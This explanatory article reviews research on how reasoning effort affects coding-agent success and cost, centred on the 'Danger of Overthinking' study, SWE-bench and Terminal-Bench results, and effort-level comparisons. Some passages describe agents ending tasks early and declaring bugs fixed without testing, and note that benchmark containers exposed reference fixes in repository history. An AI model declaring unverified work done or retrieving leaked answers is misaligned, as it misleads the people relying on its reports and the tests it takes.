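# Why extended reasoning can lower the success rate of coding agents while raising their token cost

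## What are reasoning models, coding agents and effort settings?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a software repository through tools, usually a shell and a file editor. Programmers give it bug reports and feature requests and get back changed code. Many of the models behind these agents write out long reasoning before they act. The companies that run these models let customers influence how much they reason, and charge for the reasoning by length. Some studies find that agents solve more programming tasks when they reason longer, while others find no improvement or even a decline.

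A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words that software maps to numbers. According to *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, a guide from the AI company Anthropic (Hallie, 2026), the model generates a reply one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, one of the likely tokens is added to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 such runs.

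An instruction-tuned model is trained to follow instructions and to answer or act directly. A reasoning model first writes a trace, which is intermediate text that works through the task step by step. Raschka (2026) gives this definition in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* and cautions that the word "reasoning" does not imply that the model reasons like a person. OpenAI's o1 made reasoning models popular in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 followed about four months later with a published training recipe.

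### One bug fix, step by step

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt and tools, manages the model's input and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt, and the model either writes a final message or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In native function calling, the model writes the request in a structured format it learned in training, while other harnesses extract a command from free text.

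Suppose a small Python library has a function, `parse_duration`, that turns strings such as "2h" into seconds. A user opens an issue saying that the function crashes on "1h 30m", which has a space in the middle. The harness builds a first prompt from its general instructions, the tool descriptions, the working directory and the text of the issue. The model writes some reasoning, in which it notes that the space probably confuses the parser and decides to find the function first. It then writes a request to search the repository for `parse_duration`. The harness runs the search and adds the reasoning, the request and the search result to the end of the unchanged prompt, which becomes the model's next input. OpenAI and Anthropic show customers at most a summary of the reasoning, but they pass the full text along in encrypted form, and the model gets it back at the next step.

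The model opens the file listed in the search result, reasons about the code and edits one line so that the function strips spaces from its input. It then runs the tests, and one fails. The function still crashes on "1h 30m" because the new line removes only the spaces at the ends of the string. The error message is also added to the prompt. After more reasoning, the model changes the line to remove every space and reruns the tests, which pass. It then writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop, and the changed files are the submission. The full record of the attempt, from the first reasoning to the final state of the files, is called its trajectory.

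With longer reasoning, the agent might well have caught the bad first edit, since the code contained everything needed to spot the mistake. Running the test also revealed it and took one tool call. If an outdated library on the machine had caused the crash, the agent could not have confirmed that by reasoning alone and would have had to inspect the machine.

A trajectory can include hundreds of tool calls, and each one makes the prompt longer. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and Bolin notes that both input and output count towards it. Reasoning also takes up space in the window. Once the prompt passes a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version of the conversation so far.

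Models differ in when they reason. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* describes two patterns. In the older one, the model reasons once at the start and then makes its tool calls without reasoning again. In the newer one, interleaved thinking, it can reason after every tool result. Models also differ in whether they keep their reasoning after the user sends another message. According to OpenAI's developer guide, its models before GPT-5.6 discard reasoning from earlier turns by default, while the GPT-5.6 models keep it. A benchmark task is normally a single user request, so the model's input at the last step can still include its reasoning from the first.

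### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A finding that reasoning helps or hurts can rest on any of three experiments, and they do not measure the same thing.

Some studies compare a reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model that the same developer trained separately. The Chinese company Alibaba offers a well-matched pair in its Qwen3 family. According to their model cards, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and its Thinking-2507 counterpart have the same architecture and 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active at a time, but the first has no thinking mode and the second has only a thinking mode. Alibaba had earlier combined both modes in one model but separated them to get the best quality from each, according to the statement quoted in ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning*. The two models were still trained differently,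 so if one performs better as an agent, the cause may be the reasoning text or any other difference in their training.

Other studies take one model and switch its thinking mode on or off. The original Qwen3 of April 2025 has such a switch. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes fine-tuning a single model on examples with and without thinking. To turn thinking off, the software places an empty thinking block at the start of the model's reply, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that the model has learned to respond directly after it. Because the weights stay the same, this is a much cleaner test of the reasoning stage, though still an imperfect one, since turning thinking off can cause other faults. Anthropic's *Thinking* warns that Claude Opus 5 with thinking off can occasionally write a tool call as plain text, which a harness waiting for a structured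 call would miss.

People outside the company that makes a model can't run this test on several of the strongest current ones. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject requests to disable thinking, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects an effort setting of "none".

Most users face a comparison between levels of reasoning effort on a single model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* guide lists six levels: none, low, medium, high, extra high and max. Anthropic's current models have the same scale without "none". OpenAI suggests medium or high for agentic coding, and extra high only where a customer's own tests show a clear benefit. Developers train models to respond to these levels in quite different ways, and the same level name does not mean the same thing on every model. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5.

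In an agent, the effort setting controls more than the length of reasoning. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget" and applies it to every token the model writes, including tool calls. At low effort, Claude tends to make fewer calls and combine operations, while at high effort it may make more calls and explain its plan before acting. According to Hallie, effort also affects how many files the agent reads and how much it verifies. In the `parse_duration` example, an agent at low effort might skip the test run. So when an agent does better or worse at high effort, the cause could be the extra reasoning or the different actions it took.

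### How the benchmarks score a task

Most of the evidence comes from three benchmarks. SWE-bench takes real issues from public Python projects, and SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset that human reviewers checked. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) has larger changes and contains 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, 731 of which are published. Its reference solutions average 107 lines of code across about four files, whereas 161 of the 500 Verified tasks need a change of only one or two lines.

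Both are scored the same way. The agent gets the codebase and a description of the problem, and its changes are then checked with two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the original code and must still pass afterward, to catch patches that break something else. A task counts as solved only if both groups pass.

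Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks, such as compiling software, configuring systems and training models. Its second version has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each comes with an instruction, a self-contained computing environment, a test suite and a reference solution. The tests check the state of the machine after the agent finishes. Under the protocol in *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), a report on a Korean reasoning model, that state must pass every check.

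The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. It gives no partial credit and does not account for cost, so some researchers also report cost per success, which is the expected cost of an attempt divided by its chance of succeeding. The number of tasks in a benchmark matters when the success rates of two settings differ by a few percentage points, because one task is worth 0.2 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.1 points on Terminal-Bench.

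At any effort setting, a failed task is weaker evidence of a wrong fix than it looks, because the benchmark's tests can be faulty. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* argues that rising scores on that benchmark increasingly reflect how much of it a model saw in training. In February 2026 OpenAI also reported an audit of the tasks that models often failed, which made up 27.6 percent of the set. At least 59.4 percent of the audited tasks, roughly a sixth of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The best pass rate on the public part of SWE-Bench Pro then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*. A second audit found 30 percent of its tasks broken, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in a passage quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on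 the forum LessWrong.

Many studies report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of k independent attempts passes. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the task is solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate of a single attempt, and mean@k is the average success rate over k attempts. Agents with the same mean success rate can have very different pass@k. An agent that solves each of two tasks half the time has a mean success rate of 50 percent and an expected pass@4 of about 94 percent. An agent that always solves one task and never the other has the same mean, but its pass@4 is 50 percent. Pass@k shows what a model can achieve with several attempts, while a user who runs the agent once should expect the pass@1 rate.

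### Why more reasoning was expected to help

The case for longer reasoning is strong. Anthropic points out that a model that answers in a single pass has to be right on the first try, with no scratch work and no change of approach. Each additional token also lets the model run its computation again, with all earlier intermediate results available as input. Training also encourages longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's developers rewarded correct final answers in mathematics and code, and from that alone the model learned to write out intermediate steps, backtrack and correct itself.

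In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models at several effort levels, keeping the tasks and prompts fixed. They gave each model four attempts at each question in GPQA Diamond, a set of hard, graduate-level science questions with a single answer each. Moving the model Inkling from low to medium effort raised the number of questions it solved at least once by a net 16. It solved 21 questions that it had failed at low effort, but failed all four attempts at five that it had solved at low effort. Such a loss, called a reversal, can occur by chance even if the higher setting makes no question harder, as Sun and colleagues stress.

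Reasoning can also help with tasks that take more than one step. *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which teams of agents have to take the right actions on a simulated bomb, tests Qwen-3.8-Flash under three thinking conditions. The success rate over 216 episodes was 20.4 percent with thinking off, 30.6 percent with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7 percent with no cap. Compared with no thinking, capped thinking got more teams to act at all, but wrong actions also rose from 97 to 109.

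A GPQA exam question includes everything about the problem in the prompt, but a coding agent has to search the repository for much of what it needs. Its reasoning takes up time and context window space that the search also needs. In an agent, overthinking means relying on internal reasoning when feedback from the environment was needed, which is not the same as using many tokens. Even Anthropic, which sells Claude Fable 5.2, says that most of the model's gain comes at or below high effort and that gains above it are uneven and depend on the task. This raises the question of when added reasoning fails to improve a coding agent's success rate and when it lowers it.

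## What did the first large study of overthinking in coding agents find?

*The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li and colleagues, February 2025), the first large study of overthinking in coding agents, tested 19 language models on issues from SWE-bench Verified. Another model rated how much each agent relied on its own reasoning when it needed feedback. Models with higher ratings solved fewer issues, and reasoning models had higher ratings on average than instruction-tuned ones. However, the paper's data on OpenAI's o1 suggest that longer reasoning can help coding agents, and its evidence that overthinking causes failure is weaker than the title implies.

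At every step, an agent can either act and see what happens or reason about what would happen. The paper calls this choice the reasoning-action dilemma. Acting takes time and fills the context window. Reasoning depends on the model's understanding of the repository, which may be incomplete or wrong, and an early wrong assumption can undermine every later step. Cuadron and colleagues also suspect that reasoning accumulates in the context and distorts how the model reads later tool results.

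The study's researchers use "overthinking" to mean a failure to seek or use feedback, but other researchers use the word differently. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, a paper on reasoning models that answer questions, it means spending a lot of computation on simple problems for minimal benefit, which a model can do while still getting every answer right.

### Three patterns

Cuadron and colleagues identified three ways agents in the trajectories replaced feedback with their own predictions, and illustrated each with a shortened trajectory.

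An agent in analysis paralysis keeps planning and makes little progress in the environment. In the paper's example, the agent has to resolve an issue by adding an option to skip certain checks. It writes a 20-step plan, says this comprehensive approach will produce a robust implementation, and ends the task.

Rogue actions are several actions in a single message, each of which assumes that the one before it worked. One agent had to register a class with Sphinx, a tool that generates documentation. It wrote an edit and, in the same message, two shell commands to confirm the change and run a reproduction script, before it could know whether the edit had gone through.

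Premature disengagement means the agent ends the task based on its own prediction, either because it is sure of its fix or because it thinks it cannot solve the problem. In the example, the editing tool reports that `app.py` does not exist. Although the agent could list the directory, it apologizes, writes that it cannot solve the issue without outside help, and ends the task.

None of the patterns requires a long chain of reasoning. In the `parse_duration` example, an agent might strip the spaces at the ends of the string, announce that the bug is gone and stop without running the tests. That agent has disengaged prematurely, even if it reasoned for only two sentences.

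### How the judge scored a trajectory

All models ran in OpenHands, an open-source harness, using its single-agent setup, CodeAct. Some used native function calling and others wrote their commands as structured text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read each complete trajectory, without seeing whether the fix had passed the benchmark's tests, and scored it for overthinking from 0 to 10. The researchers wanted to keep the word "overthinking" out of the prompt so that the judge would not fall back on its own definition, and they described the three patterns instead. The word still appears in the published prompt, in the name of the field where the judge enters its score.

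Agents that always interact with the environment score 0 to 3. Those that sometimes rely too much on their reasoning but never finish without checking score 4 to 7, and those that rely on it completely score 8 to 10. In the prompt's worked examples, an agent that plans in detail scores 0 if it then tries something and responds to the error. Applying the same failing fix three times in a row also scores 0, because the agent waits for the result each time. An agent scores 10 if it sends two edits in one message after an error, or if it finishes without having applied the fix. The score therefore measures whether an agent waits for feedback and has little to do with how much it writes.

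The judge could not see o1's reasoning because OpenAI does not release it. It scored o1 only on its visible messages and actions, but it could read the reasoning of open models such as DeepSeek-R1. This difference could affect comparisons between them. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026), a later analysis of agents at different effort settings, found that the visible text contains much less interpretation of tool results when reasoning is on. An agent with hidden reasoning may therefore appear to have ignored a result that it had considered.

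To check the judge, four experts scored 20 randomly chosen trajectories by hand. Cuadron and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.8 between the experts and the judge, which they call strong. Spearman's coefficient compares rankings, and the chart shows only four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-mini, o1 and QwQ. With four items, a coefficient of 0.8 means that the two rankings agree except for one swap of neighbors. If the coefficient comes from those four averages, a random ordering would score at least 0.8 one time in six. The experts also scored much more harshly than the judge, with a chart axis that runs from 3 to 9 rather than 0 to 4.

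Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the models tested, so it graded its own trajectories as well as the other models'. More recent work gives further reason for caution about such judges. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement overstated their chance-corrected ability to discriminate by 33 to 41 percentage points in every case. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) had judges look for faults in the work of research agents, and the best overall scores were 45.7 percent for reasoning and 54.5 percent for tool use. Neither paper tested the prompt from the overthinking study, but that study checked its judge on 20 trajectories, which is too few to show that it did better.

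### Higher scores went with lower success rates

Reasoning models had a mean overthinking score of 3.505, which is 57 percent higher than the mean of 2.228 for instruction-tuned models, which the paper calls non-reasoning. However, the paper's introduction describes the reasoning models' scores as "nearly three times higher".

Cuadron and colleagues then fitted a straight line to each group, with the average overthinking score of a model as X and its success rate in percent as Y:

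Ŷ = β₀ + β₁X

Each additional point on the overthinking scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower among reasoning models (slope β₁ = −7.894) and about 16 points lower among instruction-tuned models (β₁ = −15.938). The lines fit well, with R², the share of variance explained, at 0.892 for reasoning models and 0.839 for instruction-tuned models. The authors suspect that the slope is steeper for instruction-tuned models because they never learned to handle long reasoning, so they do worse when they reason at length.

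The averages come from thousands of trajectories, but the regression lines are fitted to very few points. The paper's chart has 15 labeled points, nine for reasoning models and six for instruction-tuned ones. Six points with an R² of 0.839 give a p-value of 0.010, which matches the paper's reported value. Three of the nine reasoning points are the same model, o1, at low effort, at high effort, and at high effort with native function calling.

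The paper is also inconsistent about how much data it has. The abstract and introduction give 4,018 trajectories, but the results and conclusion give 3,908. The text mentions 19 models, but the table of models lists 17. The chart of results includes Stratos-32B and a second version of Sky-T1, which would account for the other two. The paper was still unrevised in October 2025, eight months after it came out. The discrepancies don't change the overall findings, but they make it hard to tell which runs went into which average.

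Smaller models had higher overthinking scores. The study compared Qwen2.5 models at three sizes (32, 14 and 7 billion parameters) with versions that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The reasoning versions averaged 6.700 and the originals 5.001. This is the closest the study comes to a matched comparison across several models, and it supports the claim that reasoning training raises the score. But the two families had similar scores at 14 and 7 billion parameters. The original Qwen2.5 models also scored far above the 2.228 average reported for instruction-tuned models, which apparently excludes the smaller ones.

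### A comparison between models cannot show the cause

Weak models solve few issues. They also misread error messages, get the command format wrong and give up early, all of which can raise their overthinking scores. A plot of success rate against overthinking score for models of different strength would then slope downward even if overthinking itself did no harm. The smaller models in each family had higher overthinking scores, which fits this explanation.

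Failure could also cause overthinking. Cuadron and colleagues suggest something like this for small models, which they think fall back on their own reasoning after repeated failed interactions with the environment. They add that this needs further investigation.

Some of the correlation between score and failure also comes from how the score is defined. An agent that ends the task without applying a fix gets a 10, and it fails the benchmark's tests because the bug is still there, so the same event is counted in both measures. Hiding the test results from the judge does not prevent this. Without separate scores for the three patterns, nobody can tell how much of the correlation comes from this double counting.

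Two pairs of large models also do not fit the idea that reasoning models overthink more. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, scored 2.28, and Qwen2.5-32B, an instruction-tuned model of the same size from the same company, scored 2.31. DeepSeek-R1 scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from. The Qwen comparison appears in a passage on context windows that describes both models as having 32,000 tokens of context, but the paper's own table lists 128,000 for Qwen2.5-32B.

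A later study of the same benchmark shows how much pooled figures can mislead. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analyzed 9,374 trajectories from 19 agents, nearly all of which had attempted all 500 tasks. For every agent, failed attempts took 14 to 112 percent more steps than successful ones. But when they compared agents on the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not, the successful agents took more steps, averaging 44.0 against 39.6. Hard tasks lead to both long trajectories and failures, so the first comparison mostly reflected task difficulty.

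Step counts measure something different from overthinking scores, and the same-task comparison is also imperfect because stronger agents may work longer. Still, a correlation that looked universal reversed once the researchers held the task constant. The regressions in the overthinking study control for neither the model nor the task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that agents that read more code before their first edit had higher success rates (a correlation of 0.68), as did agents that spent more of their steps on validation (0.50). Both findings agree with the idea behind the overthinking score, but they are again comparisons between agents of very different strength. One agent solved 78 percent of the tasks with almost no validation.

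### o1 did better at high effort

In one comparison that kept the model the same, Cuadron and colleagues ran o1 at low and high reasoning effort, both times without native function calling. It solved 29.1 percent of the issues at high effort and 21.0 percent at low effort. Its average overthinking score was also lower at high effort, at 2.426 compared with 2.774. They conclude that a larger token allowance might reduce overthinking in agents.

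The study does not show that longer reasoning makes coding agents fail, and its one test of that idea had the opposite result. This result fits the definition of overthinking, since an agent can use extra reasoning to decide to run a test before it finishes.

The strength of this result depends on the number of tasks, which the paper never states. The study can't have run every model on all 500 tasks, because 19 full runs would have produced 9,500 trajectories. The published percentages for o1 at low effort suggest about 100 tasks. Its pass@k for one, two, three and four attempts is 21.0, 32.0, 38.0 and 39.0 percent, all whole numbers out of 100. A companion series of 21.2, 27.3, 30.3 and 29.3 percent matches 21, 27, 30 and 29 out of 99. The 29.1 percent for high effort doesn't match a whole number of tasks out of 99, 100 or 500, so the two settings may not have covered the same issues. That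 could matter because the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 196 of the 500 are fixes that take under 15 minutes.

A gap of 8 points or more in either direction would occur by chance almost one time in five, given 100 tasks at each setting and treating the two runs as independent. High effort probably helped o1, but this experiment alone can't establish that.

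The difference in overthinking scores is weaker still. The paper's text reports it as 35 percent and statistically significant, but the two averages in the table differ by 14 percent, with standard deviations of about 3 points. By an ordinary t-test with 100 trajectories per setting, a gap this large would arise by chance about 40 percent of the time. The gap is also too small to explain o1's gain of 8 percentage points in success rate. Even if the slope of −7.894 were causal, a drop of 0.348 in the score would add less than 3 percentage points.

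### Keeping the attempt with the lowest score

o1 at high effort cost $1,400 for the whole set of tasks, and at low effort $400. Cuadron and colleagues asked whether several cheap attempts could replace an expensive one. They ran o1 at low effort more than once on each issue, had the judge score every attempt, and submitted the one with the lowest overthinking score. With two attempts this solved 27.3 percent of the issues, and with three attempts 30.3 percent, slightly more than the single high-effort attempt.

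The last column of the table adds the cost per solved issue, assuming 100 tasks per run. If the runs covered all 500, every amount in that column would be a fifth as large, and the order would stay the same. The total for four attempts is four times the cost of one.

| Strategy with o1 | Total cost | Success rate | Cost per solved issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One low-effort attempt | $400 | 21.0% | $19 |
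| Two low-effort attempts, keep the lowest score | $800 | 27.3% | $29 |
| Three low-effort attempts, keep the lowest score | $1,200 | 30.3% | $40 |
| One high-effort attempt | $1,400 | 29.1% | $48 |
| Four low-effort attempts, keep the lowest score | $1,600 | 29.3% | $55 |

A single low-effort attempt is the cheapest way to solve an issue, but it solves only a fifth of them. Compared with that, one high-effort attempt costs $1,000 more and solves about eight more issues, or roughly $123 for each additional issue. Three low-effort attempts cost $800 more than one and solve about nine more issues, at roughly $86 each. A fourth low-effort attempt made the result slightly worse and raised the total cost above that of the high-effort run.

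The abstract sums this up as an improvement of almost 30 percent in performance and a 43 percent reduction in cost. Both figures are correct, but no single comparison in the study shows both, because they use different baselines. The improvement is measured against one low-effort attempt, which costs half as much as two, and the saving is measured against the high-effort run, which solved slightly more issues. The conclusion gives the improvement as 25 percent.

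These totals leave out the cost of the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had to read every trajectory in full. The $800 for two attempts is exactly twice the $400 for one, so it includes nothing for judging. With 100 tasks, three attempts produce 300 trajectories and save $200 compared with the high-effort run, so the saving disappears if each judgment costs more than 67 cents. With two attempts, the limit is about $3 per judgment.

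The paper presents this experiment as a way to save money, but it is also the paper's best evidence that the overthinking score helps predict whether an attempt succeeds. It compares attempts by the same model on the same issue, so neither the model's strength nor the issue's difficulty can explain the result. Suppose there were 100 issues and each of two low-effort runs solved 21 of them. Since 32 issues had at least one successful attempt, both runs must have solved 10, and exactly one run solved each of another 22. Choosing at random would pick the successful attempt in 11 of those 22 cases. Choosing by overthinking score picked it in about 17, and random choice would do that well less than 1% of the time.

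The judge evidently distinguished good attempts from bad ones better than chance. It is less clear that it did so by detecting too much reasoning, since it had no access to o1's reasoning. Some low-effort attempts may have stopped early without a working change, and rejecting those alone would raise the success rate. A simple rule that discards attempts with no edit or no test run might have worked as well at no cost, but Cuadron and colleagues report no such baseline.

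### What later studies add

Later researchers have mostly tested parts of the study's argument or borrowed its method. *ADORA* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, uses a prompt with the same three patterns to score overthinking. Agents have changed a great deal since the study. The strongest agent in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, solved 79.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, so findings about o1, which solved 29 percent, may not apply to newer agents.

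The study used a single harness, which limits its conclusions more than was known at the time. In *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by 126 combinations of model and harness. They tested several rules, including one that agents should run a test after changing code. They derived this rule from SHEPHERD, a study of 18 models in OpenHands that had linked failure to false termination, a pattern that resembles premature disengagement. Testing after a change was associated with success in 50 combinations and with failure in 33. A lower share of steps that produced errors was associated with success in 47 combinations, and a higher share in 48.

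Ma and colleagues suggest that a run of errors can mean an agent is persistently repairing its work in one harness, but repeating itself without progress in another. They acknowledge that their comparisons do not control for task difficulty, which could explain some of the disagreement. Even so, a behavior that predicts failure in OpenHands may predict success in other harnesses, or predict nothing. All 15 data points in the overthinking regressions come from OpenHands.

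Newer agents also fail in ways that the three patterns do not cover. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 mini issues describing bugs that did not exist. The model correctly left the code alone in 61.5 percent of cases at low effort and 65.8 percent at extra high, a difference within the margin of error. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) blocked otherwise solvable repair tasks so that the agent could not make progress without outside help. In about a third of the runs that needed help, the agent kept going until its budget ran out, although in nearly all of these it had already collected enough evidence that it was stuck. The 2025 judge would probably have given many of these runs a low overthinking score, because its prompt treats repeating a failed fix as good behavior as long as the agent waits for each result.

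## Does more reasoning lower the success rate of the same model?

When the model, tasks and harness stay the same, raising reasoning effort from low to high usually raises the success rate. Above high, results differ by model and benchmark, and some models solve fewer tasks than they did one level lower. These comparisons avoid the main weakness of the overthinking study, whose averages came from models of very different strength. However, they cannot separate the effect of extra reasoning from the effect of the different actions an agent takes at higher effort.

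### Accuracy fell in just under half of 36 comparisons

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. The abstract reports "higher reasoning effort reducing accuracy in the majority of runs". Sun and colleagues cite the result in those terms, but the underlying data are less negative than that wording suggests.

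Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 were compared with thinking off and on, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Across benchmarks and harnesses this gives 36 pairs, and in 21 of them the higher setting did not improve accuracy. The published leaderboards, excluding runs outside this analysis, show that accuracy fell in 17 pairs (47 percent), stayed the same in four and rose in 15.

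The negative balance comes entirely from the Claude models, whose success rate fell in 13 pairs, rose in nine and tied in two. For o4-mini, the success rate rose with higher effort in six pairs, fell in four and tied in two. The Claude pairs also provide little evidence about long reasoning, because they compare no thinking with a fairly modest amount. "High" meant a budget of 4,096 thinking tokens, the default in LiteLLM, the software library that connected the harnesses to the models.

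Some of the largest falls were in customer service. On TAU-bench Airline, where agents change and book flights, all three models tested did worse at the higher setting, and Opus 4.1 dropped from 54 to 32 percent. The two benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues class as software engineering are evenly split, with four rises, one tie and four falls:

| Benchmark and harness | Model | Lower setting | Higher setting |
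|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, SWE-Agent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| | o4-mini | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini, generalist harness | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.0% | 24.0% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| | o4-mini | 6.0% | 2.0% |
| USACO | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| | Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.2% | 51.5% |
| | o4-mini | 30.9% | 58.0% |

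SWE-bench Verified Mini has only 50 tasks, so every change in its rows amounts to one or two tasks. Most configurations ran once because repeats were too expensive. These six pairs are consistent with a small benefit, a small harm or no effect at all.

The only large change in the table is a gain by o4-mini, which solved about 83 more of the 307 USA Computing Olympiad problems in USACO at high effort. A model has more information to reason from in these problems than in a repository task, because the problem statement contains the full specification. Even so, the two Claude models' results changed by about ten problems or fewer, one up and the other down.

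### From low to high effort

Sun and colleagues tested newer models at more effort levels. For coding, they ran Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus-2, a harness that sends keystrokes to a terminal and reads back the screen, and SWE-Bench Pro in mini-swe-agent, which has the model issue one shell command at a time. To save money, they used only 44 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, four evenly spaced entries from the sorted list for each of 11 repositories. Each agent attempted each task once per effort level.

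The models were three versions of GPT-5.6 (sol, terra and luna), Claude Sonnet 5 and four models with downloadable weights. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran up to extra high, because max was too expensive, while the other four ran up to max. Because level names are not comparable between models, the useful comparisons run along each row. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench tasks solved, out of 89, converted from the published percentages. "Top" means extra high for the first four models and max for the rest:

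| Model | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 35 | 44 | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54 | 58 | 61 | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 68 | 68 | 76 | 73 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 67 | 51 | 57 | 63 | 67 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52 | – | – | 64 | 64 |
| Inkling | 38 | 28 | 26 | 32 | 33 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 69 | – | 72 | 65 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 58 | 50 | – | 57 | 62 |

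All seven models with both low and high reasoning settings solved more tasks at high. The gains range from three tasks for Kimi K3 to 12 each for GPT-5.6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5, and average 8.7 percentage points.

SWE-Bench Pro gives a less regular picture. The next table uses a corrected version of the benchmark, because the original containers include repository history in which an agent can find the reference fix. It shows tasks solved out of 44:

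| Model | Thinking off | Low | Medium | High | Top |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 18 | 21 | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 23 | 22 | 23 | 22 | 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 19 | 26 | 25 | 27 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 | 25 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| GLM-5.2 | 22 | – | – | 24 | 19 |
| Inkling | 19 | 11 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Kimi K3 | – | 24 | – | 23 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25 | 24 | – | 27 | 32 |

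Here four models solved more tasks at high reasoning than at low, one solved the same number and two solved fewer. Inkling solved nine more, while Claude Sonnet 5 solved four fewer. With so few tasks, a change of one or two is almost no evidence of a real difference, and most of the changes are about that size. From the lowest reasoning level to the highest, the two tables contain 11 gains, two ties and three losses.

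A larger set of runs points clearly toward a gain from more reasoning. DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long software-engineering tasks whose developers released four attempts per task at each effort setting. Sun and colleagues used these attempts to calculate how often an agent would succeed if it could retry once after a failure. Between low and extra high effort, this rate rose from 2.8 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5.6-luna, from 34.7 to 72.0 percent for GPT-5.6-terra, from 59.6 to 79.9 percent for GPT-5.6-sol, and from 43.8 to 64.2 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. For GLM-5.2, which has no low setting, it rose from 52.7 percent at high to 61.5 percent at max.

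The retry raises all of these figures above the ordinary success rate, but it applies equally to both settings. At low effort, Luna solved only five of the 113 tasks, even with four attempts at each. Since it did passably at the higher setting, it was stopping short or doing too little at low effort, rather than overthinking at the higher one.

Claude Sonnet 5 shows a similar gain on a small set of deliberately hard bug fixes. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026), both of the firm PointFive, selected 25 tasks from SWE-bench Verified whose reference fixes touch at least two files and 40 lines. They used only this structural information and did not look at which tasks a model had solved. If they had picked tasks that a model had failed at low effort, its success rate on them would tend to rise on a second attempt at any effort setting.

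They ran the tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, at three levels:

| Model | Low | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12 of 25 | 19 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17 of 25 | 18 of 25 | 16 of 25 |

Of the 25 tasks, Sonnet 5 solved seven at high effort that it had failed at low effort, and it still solved every task it had solved at low effort. A gain that large is unlikely to be pure chance. Opus 5 solved more tasks than Sonnet 5 at low effort and gained one at high effort. In an earlier round on the same tasks, it had solved 16 at low effort, so its results at all three effort levels are within a task or two of one another.

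The two models may have differed because extra effort can only add successes on tasks that the agent would otherwise fail, and the weaker model had more of these. In a separate experiment by Weinberger and Hozez with eight new, smaller tasks, both Claude models solved all eight at low effort. Maximum effort could not add any successes, and it lost one. Tasks that models already solve at low effort can show whether more reasoning hurts, but not whether it helps, so the researchers required at least one model to score between 30 and 80 percent at low effort before they ran the harder tasks at every effort level.

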